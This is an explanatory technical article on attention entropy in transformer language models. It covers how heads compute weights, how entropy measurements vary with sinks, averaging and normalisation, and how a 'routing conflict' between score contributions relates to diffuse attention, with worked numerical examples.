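# Attention entropy as a sign of routing conflict in transformer models

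## How attention routes information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by letting each position take in information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most of today's large language models descend from it. Attention, the step that moves information between positions, happens in units called attention heads. For each position, a head produces a set of weights over the positions available to it, and the entropy of those weights measures how widely the head spreads them. A wide spread may be a sign that several sources are competing for weight, depending on what the head computes.

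### Tokens, layers and the running vector

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting attention heads, reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that in many tokenisers a less common name such as "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it and two, "R" and "alph", when none does. So when a head divides its weight between two tokens, they may be parts of the same word.

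The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector for every position from the first layer to the last. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks, and each block reads the running vectors, computes something and adds the result back. The attention block carries information between positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write the update used in the Llama models as follows in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026):

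$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ holds the running vectors before block $i$, $F_i$ is the block, and "norm" rescales each vector to a standard length. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because each block only adds to the running vectors, whatever a head adds in an early layer stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

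### One head, step by step

At a given position, an attention head computes a query by multiplying the running vector there by a learned matrix. Two other learned matrices produce a key and a value for every position. The query represents what information to look for, each key represents what its position offers for matching against the query, and each value is what the head copies from that position if it attends to it.

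The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, to get the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues included this division because they suspected that large dot products would push the next step, the softmax, into a range where training signals almost vanish. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its magnitude tends to grow with the number of entries.

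Before the softmax, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so no token can draw on text that comes after it. Some models also limit how far back a token can attend. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), attention blocks in those models alternate between attending to all the preceding text and attending to a window of 128 tokens.

The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1:

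$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Another learned matrix maps this sum to the size of the running vector, and the model adds the output to that vector.

A made-up example with three tokens, "Aunt", "Sally" and "waved", shows the arithmetic. The head computes attention for "waved", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each key has four entries, so the dot products are divided by √4 = 2.

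| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| Sally | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| waved | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and the weighted sum of the values is (0.335, 0.755), which is mostly the value for "Sally" with some of the other two mixed in. The mask removes nothing here because "waved" is the last token. At "Sally" the head would attend to two positions, and at "Aunt" to only one, which would get a weight of 1 whatever its score.

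The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. Larger differences put more of the weight on the highest-scoring token. Without the division by 2, "Sally" would receive 0.867 of the weight.

Suppose "Aunt" had also scored 2. The weights would be 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output would be (0.532, 0.532). The head cannot pick one of two tied sources, so it returns a blend that matches neither. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that this averaging reduces "effective resolution", and they gave each layer several heads to counteract it. Their model had eight heads per layer, each working with 64 dimensions, compared with 512 in the running vector. The gpt-oss models have 64 query heads per layer.

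### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head does two separate jobs: its queries and keys determine where it reads, while its values and output matrix determine what it copies from there. In the example, changing the value of "Sally" from (0, 1) to (0, 3) moves the output to (0.335, 2.086) but leaves every attention weight unchanged. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model once to record all its attention weights, then runs it again with those weights fixed. In the simplified, attention-only models they study, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

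Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shows how attention separates matching from copying in ordinary text. In a rhyming poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", matching the words by their shared vowel sound, and copies only the line break. Simpler heads of the same family match a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token and copy whatever followed it. Both kinds of head copy in the same way, and the rhyming head is subtler only in how it matches.

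Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers deliberately change an internal quantity to see whether the output changes. In a common form called activation patching, they run a model on two inputs and copy an internal quantity from one run into the other. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. One was Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model lightly fine-tuned on stories in which a letter passes from person to person. In the first story, the model's last step is to read that C hands the letter to D. In the second story, C hands the letter to E, but the question follows a different chain, which ends at B.

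Wu and colleagues pasted the attention weights of selected heads from the first run into the second and kept the second run's values. If attention weights carry the choice of source, the model should read the record about C, find E there, and answer E. It did so in 71.1% of 256 cases. When they instead pasted the heads' whole output, including the content, the answer became D in 93.8% of cases. In a small model trained on walks through graphs, the two rates were 77.8% and 80.9%. The researchers had picked the heads beforehand (sixteen in Ouro, one in the small model), so the result shows that attention weights can carry a choice of source, but not that every head's weights matter this much.

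People describe attention as routing because the attention weights determine which positions a head copies information from. A head can also spread its weights and copy a little from every position it can attend to.

A head's contribution depends on the content it reads as well as on how it routes information. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take both images and text when the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that mattered for the answer gave image tokens a larger share of their attention weight when the answer followed the picture, by 0.19 to 0.24 on average. In a third model, PaliGemma, equally important heads kept roughly the same share on the image whether or not the answer followed the picture, but the content stored at the positions they read changed. A statistic computed from the attention weights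 alone could easily miss this change.

### Routing tokens to experts

"Routing" has another, probably more familiar, use in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the feed-forward block consists of many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The gpt-oss-120b model has 128 experts in each such block. The router scores all of them, and the model runs the top four and weights their outputs by a softmax over those four scores. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes the reverse, in which each expert selects the tokens it will process.

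Either way, this routing assigns a token to a set of parameters and passes no information between tokens. It also excludes every expert outside the top four, whereas the softmax in an attention head gives every visible position some weight.

Attention and expert routing are easy to confuse because both yield an entropy. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that function words and punctuation have high routing entropy, meaning that the router spreads them over many experts, and interprets this as a sign that these tokens are ambiguous. They might instead be easy enough that any expert will do. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) uses "routing entropy" to describe a spread over depth, because a layer in an attention-residual model takes a weighted mixture of what earlier layers produced. Attention entropy describes the spread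 of one head's weights over the tokens of the text, and a finding about one of these kinds of entropy does not carry over to another without separate evidence.

### Features and sinks

The running vector at a position is hard to interpret as a list of numbers, so interpretability researchers try to write it as a sum of features, which are directions that each stand for a recognisable property, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". Since an attention score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the reading position with a feature at the position read. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this decomposition to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the answer "Sally" when a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt". Part of the attention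 score came from a search for names in general and part from a search for names of aunts and uncles.

They then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the keys only, in somewhere between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, and the model began to offer generic aunt names instead. They suspect they needed so many heads because later heads make up for the ones that stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. So if intervening on a single head changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the head plays no part.

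An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that takes a large share of a head's weight and contributes little content. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. If the three-token example had a sink in front with a score of 5, the sink would take 93% of the weight, and the other three tokens would share the rest in the same proportions as before.

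*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks also keep heads from mixing the tokens' information too much, and suggests that they form inevitably in training. They can be inevitable only in the usual designs, because Sun and colleagues suppressed them without harming language modelling. As an alternative to sinks, the gpt-oss models give each head a learned extra term in the denominator of its softmax. The head's weights on actual tokens then sum to less than 1, so it can attend to no token at all.

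### Spread and competing demands

A head that spreads its weight widely is not necessarily responding to competing demands, though the tie between "Aunt" and "Sally" looks like such a case. Three scores of 0 and three scores of 9 both give weights of one third each, so the weights cannot distinguish three excellent matches from none. Some heads also have no single task over which demands could compete. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two halves of a year, links the pieces of long words and connects line breaks, three tasks with no evident relation.

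Tools for explaining attention weights are still limited. Kamath and colleagues' method explains the score of one pair of positions at a time and does not directly explain how positions compete in the softmax. Luger and colleagues say they do not know how often heads use that competition to set priorities, for example to read from one source if it is present and from another if it is not.

"Routing conflict" is a natural name for a head in this state, but the term has no standard definition in the literature, and the closest established uses describe different problems. *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model* (2024) concerns training, and calls a token conflicting when learning from it raises the average loss of the other tokens sent to the same expert. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) comes closer with "forced compromise", where one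 query has to serve conflicting demands and its softmax averages them away. But that query attends to earlier layers rather than tokens, and the paper measures the disagreement directly instead of inferring it from flat attention weights.

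## What attention entropy measures and how it is computed

One query's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a set of probabilities, summarizes them in a single number. But published values of "attention entropy" come from several different calculations, and their results can differ ninefold on the same weights.

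### One query in one head

For a query with $N$ visible positions and weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$, attention entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. A weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) takes this use of the formula from Ghader and Monz (2017), who studied attention in machine translation. In 2019, Clark and colleagues used entropy to describe the heads of BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, and Vig and Belinkov did the same for GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right.

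Entropy is 0 when one position holds all the weight, and $\log N$ when every position holds an equal share. No pattern can exceed $\log N$, because

$$\log N - H = \sum_{j} a_j \log (N a_j)$$

and the right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and an even spread, a measure of difference that is never negative. A softmax over two or more positions never quite reaches 0, since every visible position gets some weight.

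In the earlier example, the head reading from "waved" gave "Aunt", "Sally" and "waved" the weights 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. These contribute 0.344, 0.271 and 0.217 to the entropy, which totals 0.832 nats out of a possible $\log 3 = 1.099$. Normalised attention entropy is $H / \log N$, here 0.758. The effective number of tokens is $e^H$, here 2.30, meaning the weights are as spread out as an even split over 2.30 tokens.

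Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, measure entropy for each token that a Qwen3 model generates while learning to solve mathematics problems. They normalise by default because raw entropy tends to grow as more text becomes visible. But a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.5 when four tokens are visible and 0.1 when 1,024 are, while its effective number of tokens is 2 in both cases. Normalised entropy is also undefined for the first token in a text, where $\log N$ is 0.

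When "Aunt" and "Sally" both score 2, entropy rises only slightly, from 0.832 to 0.885 nats, or from 2.30 to 2.42 effective tokens. The tie raises entropy by evening out the two largest weights, but it also takes weight from "waved", which offsets much of the increase. The scale of the scores has a far larger effect. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the original pattern would have an entropy of only 0.441 nats.

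Entropy stays the same when a head's attention weights are shuffled among positions, so it doesn't show where the head reads. For this reason, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, pair it with the average distance between the reading position and the positions read. In the vision transformers they study, which treat small square patches of an image as tokens, a low-entropy head may read from a neighbouring patch or from one on the far side of the image. In text, too, Li and colleagues found that the tokens with the most concentrated attention, as measured by normalised entropy, could read from slightly further away than the others, because they picked out a few important positions in a long context.

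### Rényi entropy and how easily the weights move

Shannon entropy is one member of a family. Rényi entropy adds an order $\alpha$, which sets how much the largest weights count:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_{j} a_j^{\alpha}$$

Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ approaches Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and it has the same bounds, 0 and $\log N$. At order 2, it is $H_2 = -\log \sum_j a_j^2$.

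The choice of entropy order can change which of two heads counts as more diffuse. Suppose one head splits its weight evenly between two tokens, while another gives 0.8 to one token and 0.002 to each of 100 others. By Shannon entropy, the second head is more diffuse, with 4.1 effective tokens against 2. At order 2, it is less diffuse, with 1.6 against 2, because the 100 small weights add almost nothing to the sum once squared. Order 2 would be better here for finding near-ties between a few strong candidates, while Shannon entropy would be better for measuring how much a head picks up from the whole context.

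Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, compared Shannon and Rényi entropy for speeding up an image classifier by discarding the patches with the highest attention entropy. On photographs of aircraft with half the patches kept, accuracy was 68.4% under Shannon entropy and 80.3% under Rényi entropy of order 10. On photographs of flowers with 30% kept, it was 84.5% under Shannon entropy and 67.3% under order 10. Accuracy also jumps up and down between neighbouring settings, so part of these gaps is probably noise, and the results do not show which order is best.

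Order 2 has a further use, because it determines how far small changes in the scores move the weights. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, derive this from the Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix that holds the rate at which each weight changes with each score. Writing $Z$ for the sum of all the exponentials, the weight of position $i$ is $e^{s_i}/Z$. The quotient rule gives its response to its own score and to the score of another position $j$:

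$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z} - \frac{e^{2 s_i}}{Z^2} = a_i(1 - a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j$$

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the responses of the weights to their own scores. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i a_i (1 - a_i) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2}$$

The last step follows from the definition of $H_2$. The trace is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one token and $1 - 1/N$ when it spreads the weight evenly. If two tokens hold 0.5 each, raising one score by 0.1 shifts about 0.025 of the weight towards that token, compared with about 0.001 if they hold 0.99 and 0.01.

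Whether diffuse weights move more when scores change depends on how the movement is measured. Ostmeier and colleagues note that a Jacobian has no single measure of size, and they choose the trace, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, which limits how far any one change of scores can move the weights, gives a different ranking. An even split between two tokens has a trace and a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, while an even spread over 1,000 tokens has a trace of 0.999 and a largest eigenvalue of 0.001. A single change of scores in the right direction can therefore easily shift weights split evenly between two tokens, but it hardly affects weights spread evenly over many.

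Ostmeier and colleagues interpret a low trace as a sign that training has settled a head's attention pattern, and they use the average trace over heads to predict whether a model's answer is correct. To check the interpretation, they ran five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. On the questions where the right answer gained the most probability between checkpoints, the change in the trace was 0.0035 lower than on the middle 80% of questions. The difference is statistically clear but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that how far training moves a head depends on both the trace and the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure.

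### Averaging over heads

Most papers report entropy for a layer or a whole model, so they combine heads. They can compute each head's entropy and average the results, or average the weights and compute the entropy of the average. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "Aunt" and another puts all of it on "Sally". Each has an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is 0. Their averaged pattern is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

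The gap between the two results has a meaning of its own. For $M$ heads with weights $a^{(h)}$ and average pattern $\bar{a}$,

$$H(\bar{a}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h} H(a^{(h)}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} a^{(h)}_j \log \frac{a^{(h)}_j}{\bar{a}_j}$$

This follows from splitting the logarithm on the right into two terms. The first gives minus the mean entropy of the heads, and the second gives the entropy of the average. The right-hand side is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between each head and the average pattern, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It ranges from 0, when all heads have the same weights, to at most $\log M$. The entropy of the average is therefore never lower than the mean entropy, and the difference measures how much the heads' attention weights differ.

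If both heads had split their weight evenly between "Aunt" and "Sally", the averaged pattern would again be (0.5, 0.5), but the divergence would be 0. The average is therefore the same whether each head splits its weight evenly between the two tokens or each puts its weight on a different one.

Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer before taking the entropy. When they trained a model only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, 5 of 8 runs collapsed, while training on the lowest fifth was stable. They describe the high-entropy tokens as gathering support from many positions. That may be true of the layer as a whole, but each head could still be attending to one position, as long as the positions differ between heads.

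Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, report both kinds of average. They train a vision transformer with two extra objectives that tie groups of heads to regions of the image. For the first, they pick a box in each image, keep only the heads in the last attention layer that attend most to it, and push the model's output towards what a second copy produces from the box alone. The second objective does the same for everything outside the box.

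| Training | Mean entropy per head | Entropy of the averaged weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| With the two objectives | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

These values are normalised, and the last column is the difference between the unrounded figures. Individual heads became much more concentrated, but the entropy of their average fell only slightly. Only the gap, which roughly quadrupled, shows that the heads came to attend to different parts of the image. If the normalisation counts the 196 patches of each image, the gap grew from about 0.22 to 0.88 nats. The maximum, reached if all 16 heads disagreed completely, would be 2.77 nats.

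The disagreement did not make the model worse across the board. The model got better at separating objects from their background, and the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one benchmark, though its accuracy at naming the main object fell by about one percentage point. Heads that read from different places may be handling different parts of the task, so a large divergence alone is not evidence of a conflict.

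### Averaging over queries and layers

The order of averaging and computing entropy also matters within a single head, because a head has many queries. If a head always reads the token just before the current one, every query has an entropy close to 0. But averaging the weights of 100 queries first gives a distribution that covers 100 positions evenly and has an entropy of $\log 100$, or 4.6. *CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which speeds up the processing of long texts by skipping most of the attention computation, avoids this problem by defining a head's entropy as the mean of its queries' entropies.

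A third option is to average before the softmax. Nguyen and colleagues examine an earlier method, FlexPrefill, which builds one estimate of a head's attention by pooling queries and keys before the softmax and a second by averaging weights after it. FlexPrefill then takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two estimates, not between heads. The estimates can differ widely because pooling first lets the query with the larger scores dominate. For example, if one query scores two tokens 10 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 4, the average scores are 5 and 2, and their softmax has an entropy of 0.19. Averaging the two queries' weights after the softmax gives about (0.51, 0.49), with an entropy of 0.69.

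Even the mean of per-query entropies can hide a change at a single token. If a head divides its attention between sources only at the last token before an answer, and its entropy rises there by 1 nat, the mean over a 1,000-token prompt rises by 0.001 nats. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the mean, minimum and maximum over tokens as inputs to a classifier that separates correct from incorrect answers. For one Qwen3 model on medical questions, the classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one with probability 0.95 using the mean, 0.87 using the maximum and 0.73 using the minimum. The effect of this choice may depend on the task, since all three gave 0.92 on trivia questions.

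Researchers must also choose which layers to measure. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, sum entropy over all layers, so deeper models score higher even if their heads behave alike. Li and colleagues instead use one middle layer, but in one experiment they also measured a shallow and a deep layer. They used the entropy from each layer to decide how much each token counts in training. All three versions raised the average test score by about three points, but the gains came on different benchmarks.

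### Which positions count

Dropping a position from the calculation can push entropy either way. If it holds weight $p$, the entropies before and after are related by

$$H = h(p) + (1 - p)\, H'$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the split between $p$ and $1-p$, and $H'$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. With the sink from the earlier example in front of "Aunt Sally waved", entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.311 nats, and dropping the sink restores 0.832. In contrast, if a head gives half its weight to a sink and half to one other token, dropping the sink lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.

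Sinks are common enough that counting or excluding them affects most measurements. Nguyen and colleagues divided long texts into blocks of 128 tokens and found that the block with the most attention weight was the first or the most recent one in 91.3% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 98.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. When such a head has low entropy, it may be attending to a sink or nearby text rather than to a relevant source. Li and colleagues' formula includes every visible position, so it counts the sink.

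Some researchers leave out other tokens. Santiago Toledo and Martínez drop the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image, because it has no place in the picture. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) defines its measure over the previous tokens, rescales the weights and controls for the number of tokens. The resulting entropy helped to predict how long people spend on each word, even after accounting for how improbable the word is under GPT-2. The paper builds on work by Ryu and Lewis (2021), who linked high entropy to the difficulty readers have in matching a verb to its subject when similar nouns compete, an early case of treating diffuse attention as a sign of competition. Including or excluding the current token also affects the result. In the example without a sink, leaving out "waved" lowers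 entropy from 0.832 to 0.582.

Padding consists of filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length. A correctly masked model gives them no weight, so they add nothing to a query's entropy. They can still distort the result if $N$ includes them in the normalised form, or if the average includes their own queries. Attanasio and colleagues exclude padding but keep the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which may act as sinks.

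In the windowed layers of the gpt-oss models, $N$ is the window size, not the text length. When a head in these models leaves part of its weight unassigned, one has to either rescale the weights on actual tokens, which is equivalent to dropping a sink, or count the remainder as an additional position, which is equivalent to keeping it.

Li and colleagues also define two variants that use only some of the attention weights. Top-$k$ entropy keeps the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to 1, which caps the result at $\log k$. The head with 0.8 on one token and the rest spread over 100 others has a Shannon entropy of 1.42 nats but a top-2 entropy of 0.02, while an even split between two tokens keeps its 0.693. The fixed-position variant uses only the first 256 visible positions, so the maximum entropy is the same for texts of different lengths. Late in a long text, however, those positions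 include the sink but none of the recent words, so the result may reflect a small or unrepresentative part of the head's weight. In their experiments, the contrast between tokens with concentrated and diffuse attention held under both variants.

### A second softmax

Attanasio and colleagues wanted to stop BERT from flagging harmless sentences as hate speech because they contain words such as "woman" or "Muslim". They reasoned that a model that attends to more of the sentence would rely less on single words, so they rewarded high attention entropy during training. To compute the entropy, they average the attention weights over heads and then apply a softmax to the averages. Zayed and colleagues follow the same procedure and explain that the softmax ensures a probability distribution. The softmax is unnecessary, because each head's weights already sum to 1 and so does their average, and it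 changes the result considerably.

If the averaged weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the second softmax raises $e$ to the power of each, giving 2.460 and 1.105, and divides by their sum. The weights become about 0.69 and 0.31, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.62 nats. Since the averaged weights lie between 0 and 1, no position can get more than $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of another. With 20 tokens and all the averaged weight on one of them, the true entropy is 0, but this procedure gives 2.953 nats, where the maximum is 2.996. Padding tokens, which should have no weight, also receive some unless they are removed first.

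The second softmax affects the two studies differently. Zayed and colleagues change attention by multiplying the scores in every layer by a constant after training. This acts on the real weights, so only the entropy values they report are compressed, and their main finding still holds. On a set of tweets, the setting that made BERT fairest within a limit on lost accuracy raised its entropy, while the best setting for a related model, RoBERTa, lowered it. Attanasio and colleagues put the compressed entropy into the training objective, so their training did not maximise the ordinary entropy of the weights. They still improved several measures of bias, and the adjustable strength of the reward may offset part of the compression. But their entropy values are not comparable with those from a study that omits the second softmax.

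### What a paper has to report

The table below applies several of these choices to the same query, at "waved", with the sink in front.

| Calculation | Entropy (nats) | Normalised | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, all four tokens | 0.311 | 0.224 | 1.36 |
| Shannon, sink dropped | 0.832 | 0.758 | 2.30 |
| Shannon, sink and current token dropped | 0.582 | 0.840 | 1.79 |
| Shannon, two largest weights only | 0.191 | 0.275 | 1.21 |
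| Rényi of order 2, all four tokens | 0.141 | 0.102 | 1.15 |
| Shannon after a second softmax, all four tokens | 1.290 | 0.931 | 3.63 |

Dropping both the sink and the current token gives a lower raw entropy than dropping the sink alone, but a higher normalised entropy, since only two positions remain. The choice between raw and normalised entropy could therefore determine whether a claim that attention became "more diffuse" is true.

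To make an entropy value reproducible, a paper has to identify the model, the layers and heads, and the queries, for example every token of the answer or only the last token of the prompt. It has to list the positions it counts, including how it treats sinks, special tokens, padding and the current token, and mention any rescaling after removing some of them. It also has to give the order of the entropy, the base of the logarithm and the exact $N$ used for normalisation. It is just as important to specify whether heads and queries are averaged before or after taking the entropy, and whether layers are summed or averaged.

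Li and colleagues come close to this standard with a table that lists the layer, how they combine heads, that they do not average across layers, and the default formula. A measure's name alone is a poor guide to how it is computed. The value that Ostmeier and colleagues call "HeadEntropy" is the trace, $1 - e^{-H_2}$, averaged over tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is not in nats. Because that function is nonlinear, readers cannot recover the average $H_2$ from it. Publishing a few example weights with their entropy would let readers check their own code against the paper's.

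## What a routing conflict is and when it raises entropy

A routing conflict occurs when parts of a model's computation push the same routing choice in opposing directions. They may push it towards incompatible sources, or one part may promote a source that another suppresses. This working definition leaves out entropy so that experiments can test whether diffuse attention is a sign of conflict. Inside a head, the opposing pushes act on the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights.

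### An attention score as a sum

To see the pushes separately, write the running vector at each position $p$ as a sum of features, $\sum_m f_m(p)\,u_m$, plus an error that the features fail to capture. Here $u_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $f_m(p)$ is its strength at that position, which is zero or positive. The score that a query at position $q$ gives to position $j$ is then

$$s_{qj} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(q)\, f_n(j)\, c_{mn} + \varepsilon_{qj}, \qquad c_{mn} = \frac{u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_n}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

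where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and $\varepsilon_{qj}$ gathers every term that involves the error. A constant bias counts as a feature that is always on. If $c_{mn}$ is positive, feature $m$ at the reading position draws attention to positions that have feature $n$. If it is negative, it drives attention away from them.

The terms often agree. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". One interaction matched "Mary" with the token that had followed "Mary" earlier, and another matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. Both raised the same score, so they did not conflict.

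When the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, they found terms with opposite signs. What they call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not. The interaction between "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. With "red", the signs were reversed. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature in the queries and added a "red" one, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

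A negative term is therefore not a conflict by itself. For example, a discordance head normally doesn't attend to "banana" when the colour is right. Because only differences between scores matter, a term suppresses a source only if it lowers that source's score more than it lowers the others.

A more awkward problem is that a sum can be split in many ways. A score of 4 is also 8 minus 4, so a method that looks for opposing terms may produce them itself. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of paired query and key features to reproduce the attention patterns of several heads at once. About a thousand features, which find earlier occurrences of similar text, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The rest tended to cancel out, half adding to the scores and half subtracting, with no net benefit to the reconstruction. They call the result puzzling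 and their findings preliminary. This kind of cancellation probably reflects the training method more than the model being described.

The definition therefore needs a causal condition. Two contributions conflict only if removing either one shifts the routing, and the two removals shift it in opposite directions. Two sources are incompatible if copying from one moves the output towards an answer and copying from the other moves it away from that answer. This depends on the task and on what the heads copy, so the attention weights are not enough to determine it.

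### Three forms of conflict

Two sources can compete for one query. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In each prompt, nine things are placed in nine boxes, and the model has to say which box holds one of them, such as the jam. It can find the box by order (the jam came second, so take the second box) or by word (take the box mentioned with "jam"). To isolate the part of a head's queries and keys that carries the order, Lee and colleagues took the difference between how queries and keys vary together when the order matches and how they do when it does not. They isolated the part that carries the word in the same way.

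Both the order part and the word part affected attention. Swapping either one between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps along the same number of random directions did almost nothing. In one head's scores on an example sentence, the order part gave some support to a wrong box, B, and the word part gave some to another wrong box, A. The researchers note that such errors are easy to miss after the softmax. However, the split left part of each score unexplained, and where the two parts overlap, the method assigns the overlap to whichever part it removes first.

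One source can also be promoted and suppressed at once, when some terms in the sum above raise its score and others lower it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of a likely case, in which pressure to avoid harm affects how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question.

Finally, different heads can favour different sources at the same position. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) examines prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. It distinguishes "memory heads", which support the learned answer, from "context heads", which support the answer in the prompt, and takes the top 5% of heads for each, which would be 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The paper locates the conflict at the last token, where the two groups bring together inconsistent information. However, it sorts heads by their contribution to an answer, and two heads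 could read the same token and copy different things from it. This is a routing conflict in the sense used here only if the heads read from different sources.

### Ten visible tokens

A made-up head with ten visible tokens shows what each form does to entropy. All scores are 0 unless the table gives another value.

| Case | Score of the target or targets | Their weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
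|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | none | 0.10 each | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| One target | 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2.05 |
| Two tied targets | 4 and 4 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| One target, promoted by 4 and suppressed by 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| One target, promoted by 8 and suppressed by 4 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2.05 |
| Two unequal targets | 8 and 4 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| One strong target | 8 | 0.997 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

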